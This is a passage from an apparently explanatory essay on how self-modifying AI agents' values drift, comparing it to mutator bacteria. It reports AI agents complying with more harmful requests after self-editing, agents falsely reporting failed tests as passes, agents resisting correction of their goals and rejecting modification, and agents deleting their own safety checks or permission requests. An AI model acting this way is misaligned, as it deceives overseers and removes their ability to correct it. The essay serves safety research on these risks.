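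Even those figures probably overstate the effect, because the search favoured tests that catch out modified agents. Running the same search on a pair of unmodified agents would show how many such tests turn up by chance. When choosing the earlier tasks, the researchers also favoured those that led to updates relevant to the safety behaviour under test. SEABench can therefore show that harmful updates occur, but not what proportion of updates are harmful.

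The pairing also has a limit that Das and colleagues acknowledge: it compares an agent's whole history of updates with no updates at all. To attribute an effect to one update, they would need a second agent that differs only in that update. Researchers studying the bacterial *mutH* gene did the equivalent by adding and reversing single mutations.

Safety failures occurred even when the updates did not improve the agents. In one of the nine combinations of three models and three editable parts, Kimi K2.5 with editable tools, the modified agents completed 12.5 percentage points fewer tasks than the unmodified ones, and the judge still traced safety failures to their updates. If bad edits change values as much as good ones do, value changes would spread only by accompanying edits that are selected for other reasons.

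### Lost skill, new context or new values?

Refusals can fall for reasons other than a change in values. For example, the agent may now be able to complete harmful tasks that it used to attempt and botch. Zhao and colleagues checked for this by reading cases in which an agent had gone from safe to unsafe behaviour. In some, the memory had mainly taught the agent the right output format, which let it act where it had previously got stuck. These made up between 0 and 17 per cent of the cases on a web test, depending on the model, and between 18 and 39 per cent on a household test. Greater ability therefore explains a minority of the change, though a sizeable one for some models.

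The agent may instead be worse at noticing danger. Das and colleagues had a language model label the reasoning of Kimi K2.5 agents on their tests. The modified agents identified unsupported claims in 11 per cent of their reasoning traces, compared with 25 per cent for the unmodified agents, which looks like lost skill or attention. They also overrode a safety boundary they had stated earlier in the same trace in 39 per cent of cases, compared with 21 per cent. That is closer to a change in values, since an agent that has stated a limit has evidently noticed it. However, the traces come from tests chosen because modified agents failed them, and the differences were much smaller for GPT 5.6 Luna, for which only summaries of the reasoning are available.

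A third possibility is that the agent stays the same and only its prompt changes. Longer prompts can make models behave worse, so Zhao and colleagues replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length. On the web test, GPT-4o carried out 37 per cent of harmful requests without memories, 51 per cent with them and 38 per cent with the extra instructions. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 the figures were 17, 22 and 17 per cent. The increase therefore came from the content of the memories, which was mostly about how to get tasks done.

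For the mutator hypothesis, a shift that exists only in the prompt counts as a change of values if people copy the memories along with the agent, even though deleting the memories would restore the model's earlier behaviour. SE-Agent's refusals rose from 54.4 to 66.9 per cent after a line was added telling it to treat its notes as reference only, so the notes had not completely determined its behaviour.

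Reversing an edit may not restore an agent's original behaviour. *Layered Mutability* (2026) reports a pilot in which researchers edited an agent's description of itself, gave it memories and then reversed the edit. The agent's answers remained about as far from the originals as before the reversal. With Claude Haiku 4.5 they were slightly further, at 0.145 on a measure of difference in meaning, compared with 0.130 after the edit alone. The memories may explain this, and a difference in wording or topic isn't a difference in values. But a developer who reverses an unwanted edit can't assume that everything the agent stored in the meantime is harmless.

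The workflow result is harder to classify, because the refusal rate could have fallen without any change in the model's own disposition. AFlow began with a single request to the model for an answer. After 20 rounds of optimisation on coding problems, the best workflow generated three answers and had the model combine or choose between them. Suppose the model still refuses a malicious request 36.3 per cent of the time on each attempt, and the last step uses any answer that isn't a refusal. If the attempts were independent, all three would be refusals in only $0.363^3$, or 4.8 per cent, of cases, which is close to the measured rate of 5.6 per cent. Attempts at the same request tend to have the same outcome, so this calculation is only approximate.

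The agent as a whole still refuses less often, and copies of the workflow will too. Testing only the model would not reveal this.

Testers also have to keep conditions constant. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) points out that models can behave differently when they appear to be under observation or in training, and that such differences alone don't establish drift between updates. An agent that has learned to recognise a test could look stable, or even improved, while its behaviour outside tests got worse.

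### Agents that kept their stated values

*When LLMs Modify Themselves* (Stroganov, 2026) gives the clearest report of stability. Six models rewrote their own standing instructions, starting from an empty prompt. Each model drafted a new prompt, tested it in conversations, and then either adopted it or declared that it had finished. In some of the 54 runs, the models had to improve themselves or make themselves happier, and in others they had no goal. Honesty, clarity and curiosity recurred in the prompts of all six models and survived even in a GPT-4o run with more than 100 rewrites.

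Stroganov also searched the 134 prompts that models had written without an assigned goal for words related to domination, deception and seeking power, and found none. This is mildly reassuring about what models write without a goal, but the search covered only text. An agent's conduct can change while its instructions still include the word "honesty".

The edits may also have been too weak to change anything. Stroganov had models answer the same question under a prompt and its successor, then asked a blind judge which answer was better. For GPT-4o, the judge had no consistent preference in any of 20 comparisons, although about 30 per cent of the distinct words in each new prompt were not in the previous one. If the rewrites didn't affect GPT-4o's answers, we would expect its values to look stable.

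This is a problem for methods that use wording to detect drift. *SAHOO* (2026), a framework for keeping self-improving systems within constraints, counts a change in vocabulary as one level of alignment drift because different word patterns may accompany different values. By that measure, GPT-4o would have been drifting constantly. SE-Agent's strategy notes were ordinary advice about fixing software, yet its refusals of malicious requests fell by 45 percentage points.

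Values can also move in the safer direction. Zhao and colleagues let agents remember harmful tasks as well as harmless ones. When the memories included refusals, unsafe behaviour rose much less, but the agents became too ready to refuse and completed fewer harmless tasks. A company that chose which agents to copy by task success alone would tend to pass over the more cautious ones.

### What decides where a value ends up?

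That tendency can be put in numbers. If people copy the answers or agents they prefer, a value moves only when the candidates differ in it and when the preference is correlated with it. Let $\sigma$ be the spread of the candidates' value scores, measured as a standard deviation, and let $r$ be the correlation between those scores and the judge's preferences. Then, roughly,

$$\text{average of those kept} - \text{average of all candidates} \approx r\,\sigma .$$

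This is the selection term of the Price equation in another form, because a covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations. The one missing here is the standard deviation of fitness, which depends on how strict the selection is. When a judge keeps the best two of six and the scores follow a bell curve, those two average about 0.95 standard deviations above the mean, which is close enough to 1 to leave out.

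Suppose a model chooses a risky gamble half the time on average, with a spread of 0.2 between candidate answers, and the judge's preferences correlate at 0.5 with risk-taking. The answers the judge keeps will average about 0.6. If the model trains on them and learns to resemble them, its next set of answers will start from about 0.6.

In a 2026 experiment, the experimenter first trained a tendency into each of two small models, Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B, either to prefer risky gambles or to write insecure code. In every round, the model wrote six answers to each prompt, a judge kept two, and the model trained on those. Over 367 rounds, spread multiplied by correlation accounted for 80 per cent of the variation in how far the kept answers differed from the rest.

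Measurements from the first round alone predicted a run's final value with an average error of 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.43 for assuming that the value would not change. In one run, a model had become strongly inclined to gamble, and it became less so when the experimenter switched to a judge that always preferred the safest answer. In another, the answers had become so alike that the value could no longer change, and mixing in answers from the original model allowed it to change again.

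The judge in this experiment chose between answers that directly expressed the value. If a company selected coding agents by test scores, $r$ would instead be the correlation between coding performance and, say, asking for permission. If better coders ask less often, selection for coding will reduce asking. If there is no correlation, selection won't push the habit in either direction, and the habit will change only through passengers and any bias in the edits. Nobody appears to have measured this correlation in a population of self-modifying agents.

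*Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) describes language models that make mutated copies of themselves, and it gives an idea of what happens to traits that are not selected for. In one lineage, selection favoured better control of a task, and the score rose from 0.475 to a perfect 1 by step 107. A mutation at step 2 had doubled the computation a copy required, but this did not count against the lineage. At step 97, the part that writes mutations damaged itself and could no longer produce three of its twelve letters. As in the bacteria on glucose, abilities that selection did not maintain decayed while the selected one improved. The traits in this lineage were computing requirements, facts and working parts, none of which resembles a value.

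### One direction or a wider spread?

Suppose a hundred agents each refuse 90 per cent of harmful requests. After many edits, they might all refuse 80 per cent, which would be a shift in their values. Or half might refuse 100 per cent and half 80 per cent. The average would still be 90 per cent, but the agents would be less predictable, and only this second kind of change is instability.

A developer who knows that self-editing consistently lowers the refusal rate by about ten points can allow for it. But if edits change agents' values in different directions, the population's values will depend on which agent happens to find the best improvement and so gets copied.

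Most of the experiments above can detect only a shift in the average. For Absolute Zero and SEAgent, Shao and colleagues tested models that other researchers had released, typically one trained descendant of each starting model. Training the same model ten times would show how much its descendants differ. The consistent fall across different models suggests a real bias towards compliance, and the obvious source is that the agents learn from tasks that reward getting things done.

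The gambling and insecure-code experiment showed some signs of scatter. Even among runs that differed only in their random seed, some scores rose and others fell. Small early differences changed the model's answers, which changed how well they matched the judge's preferences in later rounds. The final scores had a standard deviation of 0.37, which is large on a scale from 0 to 1, although differences in the runs' conditions may explain some of that spread.

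Grok-4's attempts to make itself happier also diverged across Stroganov's three runs. One version kept its identity as Grok throughout, another kept the name but lost its references to science fiction at the end, and the third renamed itself Lumen at the first edit. SEABench had 242 tests that only the unmodified agent failed. This could mean that some updates made agents safer, though some of these results would also occur by chance.

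Edits by language models may make agents diverge less than random mutation would. In *Mutation Without Variation* (2026), models repeatedly rewrote a program for 300 steps with no selection on the results. Most of these chains of rewrites kept returning to a small number of programs, though the strength of this tendency varied greatly with the model and the wording of the prompt. If edits to an agent's instructions behave the same way, lineages might settle on a few typical sets of values, whatever their history. Those values could be bad, but a developer could identify them in advance.

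### The missing measurement

Biologists can measure the effects of mutation alone by repeatedly restarting populations from single cells, which minimises selection. They start many such lines from one ancestor and, after many generations, compare the lines with the ancestor and with each other.

Researchers could do the same with agents, starting, say, 50 lines from identical copies of one agent and letting each make one edit to itself after every task. They would keep every edit that left the agent able to run, regardless of its effect on performance. At intervals they would switch off self-editing and test each line's values and skills separately, using the same tests each time. Another 50 copies would do the same tasks without editing themselves.

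If each edit changes a value score by $m$ on average, with variance $v$, and the edits act independently, then after $t$ edits

$$\text{average change} = mt, \qquad \text{variance between lines} = vt .$$

The average effect of an edit measures the direction of change, and the variance measures instability. Suppose each edit lowers an agent's refusal rate by 0.1 percentage points on average, with a variance of 0.25. After 100 edits, the refusal rate would have fallen by an average of 10 points across lines, with a standard deviation of 5 points between them. If the average effect were zero and the variance were 1, the average refusal rate would stay the same, but the standard deviation between lines would be 10 points. Real edits probably aren't independent, and a refusal rate can't go above 100 per cent, so the researchers would need to test the lines several times to see whether the change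 levels off.

The experiment would also show whether edits that raise capability change values more than other edits do. The researchers could record how each edit affects performance and values. If the helpful edits shift values in a particular direction, selecting for performance will push the population's values that way. If they shift values no more than useless edits do, any value change that spreads with them does so only because it happened to accompany a performance gain.

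Parts of this have already been done. The program-rewriting chains in *Mutation Without Variation* had no selection, and one model was run in 30 independent chains for each of four prompts, but the researchers measured programs rather than values. Stroganov's GPT-4o runs adopted more than 96 per cent of the drafts they produced, which is close to having no selection, but the analysis of values covered only the text of the prompts. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) treats as an open question whether a self-improving loop without human input can preserve a safety property from one cycle to the next. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, describes measuring self-improvement well enough for governance as the field's "most underpopulated niche".

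The main practical difficulty is that agents select among their own edits. An agent that tries a change and reverts it after seeing the result has already applied a performance test. Researchers could forbid reverting to measure the raw effect of editing, or allow it and count only the surviving edits, which would be closer to how agents work in practice. The difference between the two results would show how much an agent's own checking protects its values.

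The tests would also have to be large. If identical agents each refuse 90 per cent of harmful requests and each gets 200 requests, chance will give their scores a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points. A true spread of 5 points between lines would still be visible, but seeing a spread of 1 point clearly would take several thousand requests per line.

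## What would remove agents whose values have changed?

Most of a mutator bacterium's bad mutations slow its own growth, but a change in an AI agent's values may not make the agent work any worse. If it doesn't, people will go on copying the agent, and only a check that looks for the change will remove it. Developers and agents themselves can both run such checks, but neither are likely to find every change.

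### What a value change does to copying

Some value changes make people stop copying an agent. An agent that starts refusing ordinary work finishes fewer tasks and is replaced by agents that finish more. This works much like load in bacteria, and a large enough improvement can outweigh it. In the invented company where three edits in ten were ruinous, agents with the improvement multiplied 1.4-fold per round. If the improvement had arrived together with a value change that reduced an agent's copies by 20 per cent, the line would still have multiplied 1.12-fold per round and gained on the fixed agents. Only a reduction of more than about 29 per cent would have stopped it from gaining. A line with the same improvement and unchanged values would have done better still, but such a line might not have existed.

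Selection also can't reliably remove a change that only slightly reduces how often an agent is copied. In a population of $N$ agents, drift usually outweighs any difference in copying that is much smaller than $1/N$. In a company with 200 agents, a change that reduced an agent's copies by 0.1 per cent would therefore disappear hardly more often than it would by chance.

For selection to remove an agent whose values have changed, the change must also make the agent look less successful before it is copied. An agent that reports failed tests as passes looks more successful than an honest one until somebody relies on its work. If the company chooses which agents to copy every week and the false reports take months to surface, selection favours the dishonest agent in the meantime.

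Other value changes don't affect copying at all, like the mutations through which Lenski's bacteria, living on glucose, lost the ability to use other nutrients. Suppose 5 per cent of edits change a value in this way, whether or not the edit improves the agent. Any agent alive after 100 rounds has a single line of ancestors. The value changes didn't affect which ancestors got copied, so they are as common along that line as among edits in general. If the line made one edit per round, it has picked up about five value changes. That number doesn't depend on how many agents the company has or how strictly it selects for performance. Geneticists reason the same way about neutral mutations, which become fixed at the rate they arise.

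A mutator effect matters here because it determines how many edits a line contains. A line that edits itself once every ten rounds would pick up an average of half a value change in the time that a line editing itself every round picks up five. If selection replaces the first kind of line with the second, value changes accumulate ten times as fast, even though selection never acts on a value.

Other value changes make an agent more likely to spread. In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026) tested whether an agent's values affect its scores. Their agent, which ran on Claude Opus 5, improved a program for each of six coding tasks over 15 sessions of up to 30 minutes. Its instruction file contained either one of four value statements, based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of human values, or a sentence saying it had no values.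 The statement for openness to change asked it to prefer bold transformations to safe, incremental ones. The researchers ran each version ten times per task and scored the final programs on data the agent had never seen.

The table converts their pooled effect sizes into the share of pairings that each group would win against agents with no values if there were no ties. The p-value is the probability of a difference in average scores at least this large if the values made no difference.

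| Instruction | Pairings won against "no values" | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | 69% | below 0.001 |
| Self-enhancement (achievement and power) | 54% | 0.65 |
| Unrelated text of similar length | 47% | 0.36 |
| Self-transcendence (concern for others) | 42% | 0.04 |
| Conservation (security, conformity and tradition) | 37% | 0.003 |

A company that used these scores to choose which agents to copy would favour openness directly, and conservation would become rarer. On one task, a programming-contest problem, every run with openness beat every run with conservation. The openness and conservation statements were guidance on how to choose the next change to a program, and nobody tested whether they made the agents safer or less safe. The results do show that selection can act on a disposition towards caution, and may work against it.

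How much an agent's values show in its scores depends on the task. In the number game 2048, the average scores for the different values spanned 1.81 standard deviations when the agent could rewrite the whole program, but only 0.70 when the search engine was fixed and the agent could only adjust settings. The advantage of openness over conservation also disappeared with Claude Haiku, a weaker model.

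Liang and colleagues also let agents revise their own value statements, but only on the contest problem. The gap between the best and worst groups shrank to about a third of its size, because openness scored lower than before and conservation scored higher. So editing alone didn't lead the agents to the values that scored best. If those values took over a population, it would probably be because people kept copying the agents that happened to have them. Agents that modify themselves often would arrive at those values sooner, and the value change would then be one of the gains that spread the habit of self-editing.

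### What can developers' tests catch?

Suppose each change that an agent proposes has a 5 per cent chance of altering a value, and a developer's tests catch 80 per cent of the proposals that do. One proposal in a hundred then alters a value and gets through. After $n$ proposals, the chance that at least one has got through is

$$1-(1-0.05\times 0.2)^n ,$$

which is about 10 per cent after 10 proposals and 63 per cent after 100. Both rates are invented, but any test that misses a fixed share of changes will eventually let one through if the agent keeps proposing them.

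The formula assumes that the developer tests each proposal once and that proposals are independent, so one value change getting past the tests is no evidence about whether the next one will. The table shows what happens to the same 5 per cent and 80 per cent under other assumptions.

| How the tests miss value changes | At least one through after 10 proposals | After 100 | Average number through after 100 |
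|---|---|---|---|
| One test, with independent misses | 10% | 63% | 1 |
| Two tests, with independent misses | 2% | 18% | 0.2 |
| Two tests with the same blind spot | 10% | 63% | 1 |
| One test that misses every change by one agent in five, and none by the others | 8% | 20% | 1 |

A second test helps a great deal if it catches changes that the first misses. It adds nothing if it misses the same changes, perhaps because the same people wrote both tests.

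In the last row, blind spots are concentrated in some lineages. For example, one agent in five might make all its changes in how it talks to other agents, while the tests cover only conversations with people. The average number of value changes that get through is still one per agent, even though the chance of a failure after 100 proposals drops from 63 to 20 per cent. All of those changes occur in that fifth of the agents, at about five each.

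The outcome also depends on what the company does when a proposal fails the test. If it rejects the proposal but keeps the agent, the undetectable lines stay at one in five. If it discards the agent too, only 0.6 per cent of the detectable agents are left after 100 proposals each, because each had to avoid a value change every time. All the undetectable agents survive, and they now make up about 98 per cent of those that remain. The company has selected for agents whose value changes its tests can't detect, even though no agent tried to deceive anyone.

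Discarding agents does at least select against self-editing, because every removal adds to the self-modifiers' load. The effect is small at these rates. If the tests remove 4 per cent of self-modifiers each round, the improved line in the earlier example multiplies 1.34-fold instead of 1.4-fold. A perfect test, which removed all 5 per cent whose values had changed, would only lower the figure to 1.33, so self-modifiers would still fill the population, though with its original values intact.

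Value changes persist, so a developer has more than one chance to find them. Suppose the company retests every agent in every round and repairs any that fail. If misses are pure chance, a fifth of the changes survive their first test, a twenty-fifth survive the second, and so on. The average number of undetected changes per agent is then

$$0.05\times(0.2+0.2^2+0.2^3+\dots)=0.0125,$$

or about one for every 80 agents, however many rounds have passed. This is a far better result than 63 per cent. But if the tests contain no situation in which the change would show, every repetition misses it again, and the 63 per cent stands. Repeating a test is therefore useful against an agent that behaves inconsistently, while a blind spot calls for a different test.

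### What happens when tests decide which models get copied?

In the examples so far, a company selects for performance and tests for values separately. If the tests decide which models people build on, selection favors models that do well on the tests. Eicher (2026) simulated this with populations of abstract models in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*. Each model is a set of "beliefs", and each belief has one number for how good it looks on a test (its alignment signal) and another for how much good or harm it does in the world (its true value).

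A test consists of questions, and each question brings out some of a model's beliefs. The model's score $F$ is the average signal of the beliefs that the questions bring out. Its chance of becoming a parent is

$$p_i=\frac{e^{\beta F_i}}{\sum_j e^{\beta F_j}},$$

where $\beta$ sets how strict selection is. If one model scores 0.7 and another scores 0.5, the first is 1.2 times as likely to be chosen when $\beta$ is 1, and 20 times as likely when $\beta$ is 15. Offspring are exact copies of their parents in the simpler versions. In others, mutation sometimes swaps a belief for a random one. Harm never affects reproduction except through the test score.

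Eicher calls a belief deceptive if it looks good on the test but does harm, which doesn't imply that the model intends to deceive. In the simplest version, the two numbers follow bell curves with a correlation of $\rho$, and the share of deceptive beliefs at the start is

$$\frac14-\frac{\arcsin\rho}{2\pi}.$$

That comes to 25 per cent if the test gives the evaluator no information about true value ($\rho=0$), and 10 per cent if $\rho$ is 0.8. When $\rho$ was zero, selection raised the final share to about 35 per cent, because the test removed beliefs that looked bad and half of those that looked good were harmful. The final share fell as $\rho$ rose, and reached zero only when the test matched true value perfectly. When $\rho$ was 0.8, deceptive beliefs still became fixed in some runs, and the number varied between runs.

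With exact copying, the population ends up with whatever beliefs its successful founders had, good or bad. Stricter selection mostly made this happen sooner, and at a $\beta$ of 15 the population settled almost at once. The final share of deceptive beliefs stayed between 19 and 21 per cent at every strictness tried.

A second version drew the beliefs from three clusters, which Eicher calls benign, neutral and deceptive. When the deceptive cluster supplied 10 per cent of the beliefs, 32 per cent of the final population's beliefs were deceptive. Eicher finds this troubling, but the 32 per cent counts every belief that looks good and does harm, whichever cluster it came from. Because the clusters overlap, some beliefs from the benign and neutral clusters also fit that description, so the deceptive share must have been above 10 per cent from the start.

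At a $\beta$ of 15, mutation raised the models' average test score from 0.70 to 0.96 without making them better for the world. Their average true value was slightly negative, and it fell from -0.058 to -0.083 as selection became stricter. When the questions also tended to bring out similar beliefs together, the score reached 0.99. Eicher observes that beliefs with a poor signal could then spread alongside beliefs with a good one, and compares this to genetic linkage.

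The last set of simulations changed the tests. Making the questions more alike raised scores by 0.137 compared with the baseline, and the population settled quickly, which is what a shared blind spot would produce. Adding questions aimed at common deceptive beliefs did not help by itself, and true value fell by 0.060. Improving the evaluator, so that $\rho$ rose over time, cut the share of deceptive beliefs by 4.4 percentage points but lowered scores by 0.101. Eicher calls this an "economically destructive choice", since a developer who did it alone would have models that looked worse.

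Only the combination of a better evaluator, changing questions and mutation did well on all three measures. It cut the deceptive share by 8.7 points and raised true value by 0.122, while scores stayed about the same. Eicher compared the combination with the baseline but didn't test its ingredients in pairs, so the changing questions may have contributed little. Mutation presumably helped by supplying new beliefs, since without it even a better evaluator can select only among beliefs the population already has.

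Every model in these simulations mutates at the same rate, so the simulations can't show a mutator spreading. They do show that when a test measures values imperfectly, more variation gives selection more ways to produce models that pass the test without having the values its writers wanted.

### Would an agent protect its own values?

An agent can inspect an edit to itself before making it, which a bacterium can't do with a mutation. Omohundro (2008) argued in *The basic AI drives* that almost any sufficiently advanced AI would try to protect its goals from modification. If he is right, capable agents would reject many of the edits that would change their values, leaving fewer changed agents for developers to remove.

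He explained the reasoning in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk on the paper. An improvement to a system's own software raises its performance from then on, so the system has a strong reason to make one. But an edit that subtly changed its goals would make it act badly from then on, by the standard of its current goals. A system that loves books would not accept a change that made its future self burn them. A system would therefore study itself carefully before making any edit, and write its goals down clearly so that later versions could not mistake them.

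Omohundro allows three exceptions. A goal might refer to how it is stored, so that changing the stored goal fulfils it. A system might delete part of a long description of its goals to save space. Or it might adopt a desire for revenge and let its rivals know, because a believable threat would deter them from attacking. He thinks the first two are unlikely in practice. The third matters more for selection, because it shows that an agent's old values can give it a reason to adopt new ones. By the same reasoning, an agent that wanted many copies of itself might adopt whatever values made people copy it.

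Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, formalized the argument and found that it holds for only one of three kinds of agent, which differ in how they evaluate the future. In their model, each action does something in the world and also sets the agent's next policy (its rule for choosing actions) or its next utility function (its measure of how good an outcome is). Utility at each step lies between 0 and 1, and the agent cares less about later steps, multiplying the weight it gives them by $\gamma$ with each step.

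| Agent | Whose utility function judges the future | Who it expects to be acting | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Its future self's | Its present self | Gives itself a utility function that is always satisfied |
| Ignorant | Its present self's | Its present self | Doesn't care whether it modifies itself, and may do so by accident |
| Realistic | Its present self's | The modified agent | Makes only changes that are harmless by its present utility function |

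They illustrate the difference with a chess-playing agent that finds a bug that lets it set its own utility to 1 for ever. If $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the agent expects an average utility of 0.5 per step from playing properly, its total is $0.5/(1-0.9)$, or 5. A hedonistic agent uses the bug because doing so would raise its total to 10, the maximum. A realistic agent uses its original utility function to evaluate how its changed self would play. If that self played carelessly and averaged 0.1, the total would be only 1, so the realistic agent leaves its utility function alone.

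The proof for realistic agents relies on strong assumptions. The agent must know what each self-modification will do and start with the best possible policy for its utility function. Its utility function and its beliefs about its surroundings must not depend on which modifications it has made. The result also covers only the situations the agent actually reaches, so a modified version could be badly prepared for unexpected ones. A present-day coding agent falls far short of these assumptions, since it has no written utility function and often finds out what an edit does by trying it.

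Even under those assumptions, the guarantee covers only what the agent's own utility function measures. Suppose an agent cares about finishing software tasks and asks for permission only because a line in its instructions tells it to. Deleting the line is harmless by its own standard, so a realistic agent might do it. Everitt and colleagues add that such an agent would resist designers who wanted to correct a mistake in its utility function. An agent whose values had already changed would protect its new values just as carefully. Goal preservation could therefore slow drift in an agent's values but also make past drift harder to reverse.

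Training can affect how readily a model accepts changes to itself. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) reports that some models rejected modification and approved of copying themselves more often after fine-tuning gave them a description of what they are. This could happen even when the description contained no goals or preferences. The study measured only the models' stated preferences in written scenarios, where they had no tools or access to their own weights, so they might not act this way.

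### From proofs to tests

The proof that a Gödel machine needs before each rewrite is a much stricter self-check. In Schmidhuber (2003), *Gödel Machines*, part of the program searches for proofs while the rest deals with the world, and each proof has to show that

$$u(\text{rewrite now}) > u(\text{keep the present program and go on searching}),$$

where $u$ is the expected utility by its present utility function, including the cost of the computing time. The right-hand side covers every rewrite that the machine might find later, so it won't take a small improvement now if it can expect more from waiting. It may even change its utility function, but only if it can prove that the new one is better by the standards of the old.

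This safeguard rules out some improvements. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so even a machine with unlimited computing power would have to pass over some useful rewrites. A machine with limited time and memory would also miss any rewrite whose proof takes too long to find.

The machine has to prove only that a rewrite is better as a whole, so the rewrite can include changes that don't contribute to the improvement. If a rewrite doubled the speed of a subroutine and also dropped a courtesy that the utility function doesn't count, the machine could still prove that the rewrite was better overall. Schmidhuber also describes a relaxed version that accepts any rewrite it can prove is no worse. That version could drop the courtesy even without the gain in speed. In both versions, the proof requirement wouldn't protect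 anything the developer had left out of the utility function.

In practice, agents test their edits. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) describes an open model with 27 billion parameters that directly edits its own weights to become more accurate. It compares each edited version with the original on the same problems, using the same random seeds, and keeps or drops the edit according to the result. This comparison can show that accuracy went up, but it could miss a value change that doesn't affect the answers to those problems.

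Tests that an agent writes for itself may also share the agent's blind spots. In Stroganov's experiments, where models rewrote their own standing instructions, each model decided how to test its drafts. When the goal was improvement, GPT-4o held 531 test conversations. None involved a crisis or an ambiguous request that could be either innocent or harmful, and only 4 per cent raised an ethical problem. Its tests would therefore have missed an edit that made it worse in a crisis. It asked follow-up questions in 162 conversations but never challenged the draft's first answer. Claude Opus 4.5 held 122 conversations, of which 21 per cent raised an ethical problem and 8 per cent involved an ambiguous request. It challenged the draft in seven of the nine conversations that had follow-ups.

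### What does checking cost?

The more careful models in Stroganov's experiments also changed themselves far less. Claude Opus 4.5 rejected 72 per cent of its own drafts, held about 14 test conversations in each round of revision, including rounds in which it adopted nothing, and stopped after an average of about three versions. GPT-4o rejected under 4 per cent, held about three conversations per round, and usually continued to the limit of 20 versions. Most of GPT-4o's extra versions seem to have brought no improvement. If some of them had, a company selecting for performance might have preferred the model that checked less.

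Whether selection favours careful agents depends on what their checks find. Take the improved agents in the invented company again, with two copies each and three ruinous edits in ten. Suppose a check costs an agent a fraction $k$ of its copies, because the agent gets less work done, and catches a fraction $d$ of the ruinous edits in time to cancel them. A line of careful agents then multiplies each round by

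$$2\times\bigl(1-0.3(1-d)\bigr)\times(1-k).$$

If the check catches half the ruinous edits, careful agents multiply 1.7-fold, before subtracting any copies lost to the work of checking, compared with 1.4-fold for careless agents. The careful agents stay ahead as long as that work reduces their copies by less than about 18 per cent. Selection for performance would then spread the habit of checking without anyone asking for it.

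A check that looks only for value changes saves no copies, so $d$ is zero and careful agents are at a disadvantage if the check slows their copying at all. If careful and careless agents start in equal numbers and the check means careful agents make 10 per cent fewer copies per round, they make up 11 per cent of the population after 20 rounds. If they make 1 per cent fewer, they make up 45 per cent after 20 rounds and 27 per cent after 100. In a company with only a few dozen agents, drift would matter more than a 1 per cent difference, and careful agents might well take over by luck.

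If careful agents improve more slowly, hitchhiking becomes more dangerous for values, because the agents that find improvements first are disproportionately the ones that didn't check their edits. The company then copies those edits along with the improvement. The conservation result in Liang and colleagues' experiment suggests that a cautious style can reduce performance, but it doesn't measure the effect of checking, because all the agents had the same instruction to verify their work. The conservation statement influenced which changes they attempted.

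If checking takes few resources, or saves more than it uses by catching ruinous edits, the habit of self-editing spreads more easily. A larger share of the surviving edits is useful, which strengthens the first link. The second link weakens only if the same check also detects changes in values. An agent that reads every line of an edit might notice that it removes a request for permission, but one that only runs the edited program to see whether it still works would not.

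Careful agents may also edit themselves more often because each edit is safer, and that can cancel the benefit of being careful. Suppose 5 per cent of edits alter a value. A careless agent that makes one edit per round picks up 0.05 value changes per round on average. A careful agent that catches 90 per cent of such changes but makes ten edits per round picks up the same number.

The self-check may be the closest thing an agent has to a repair gene. Both take time and reduce the number of changes that get through. If the check is part of the program that the agent can edit, an edit can weaken or remove it. The agent would then work faster, and more of its bad edits would survive, much as a bacterium that loses *mutH* or *mutS* is left with more uncorrected errors. This would make the agent a stronger mutator even if it made no more edits than before.

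A developer can prevent this by keeping the check where the agent can't change it. In their main experiments, Liang and colleagues restored the value statement and the safety rules to their original wording before every session, so an agent would have gained nothing by editing either. But the agent's code and notes carried over between sessions, and a changed habit could have survived in those.

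## What happens when improvements pass between lineages?

A habit of self-editing can hitchhike only while the improvements it produces stay with the agents that have the habit. If engineers take a better testing tool out of a self-modifying agent and install it in every agent the company runs, agents that don't edit themselves get the same benefit without the damage that self-editing does. The habit then loses its advantage and may become less common. But if the tool also changes what an agent pursues or refuses to do, that change reaches every agent too.

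Recombination should hold back mutators in sexual populations for the same reason. The theory is simple, but experiments have struggled to isolate the effect.

### How quickly does recombination separate two traits?

Geneticists measure the association between a mutator and a beneficial mutation by $D$, the share of genomes that carry both minus the share that would carry both by chance. Suppose half of all genomes have the mutator and a tenth have the beneficial mutation, always together with the mutator. Chance alone would put both in 5 per cent of genomes, but 10 per cent have both, so $D$ is 0.05. If mating is random and selection plays no part, then

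$$D(t) = D(0)\,(1-r)^t ,$$

where $D(0)$ is the association at the start, $D(t)$ is what remains after $t$ generations, and $r$ is the chance that recombination separates the two genes in one generation. It is zero when offspring copy one parent whole, and 0.5 when the genes are on different chromosomes.

At $r=0.5$ the association halves every generation, so an eighth of it remains after three. In the example, $D$ has fallen to about 0.006 by then, and only 56 per cent of the genomes with the beneficial mutation still have the mutator, compared with 50 per cent in the population as a whole. At $r=0.01$, 97 per cent of the association remains after three generations, and the association takes 69 generations to halve.

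Selection counters this decay by multiplying the genomes that carry the beneficial mutation. If the mutation raises fitness by a fraction $s$, and the mutation and the mutator are both rare, each generation multiplies the number of genomes carrying both by $(1+s)(1-r)$. With a 10 per cent benefit, that number grows only if $r$ is below about 9 per cent. At $r=0.5$ it shrinks by almost half each generation, so the mutation keeps spreading without the mutator.

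### Mutators in sexual and asexual yeast

In 2011 Raynes and colleagues tested this prediction in baker's yeast, which can reproduce with or without sex. They deleted the repair gene *MSH2*, which raised the mutation rate about sixtyfold, and mixed these mutators with ordinary cells in roughly equal numbers. Every day they moved a thousandth of each culture to fresh medium, where the cells went through about ten generations.

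Some of the populations were diploid, with two copies of each chromosome per cell, and reproduced asexually. A second set was diploid but also reproduced sexually after every three days of growth, when the researchers prompted the cells to form spores, killed those that didn't, and let the spores mate at random. A third set was haploid, with one copy of each chromosome, and reproduced asexually.

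| Populations | Mutators over about 150 generations | Estimated selection per generation |
|---|---|---|
| Asexual diploid | Rose in all ten and came close to fixation in seven | 2.3% in favour |
| Sexual diploid | Fell towards loss in all | 7.0% against |
| Asexual haploid | Fell towards loss in all ten | 3.1% against |

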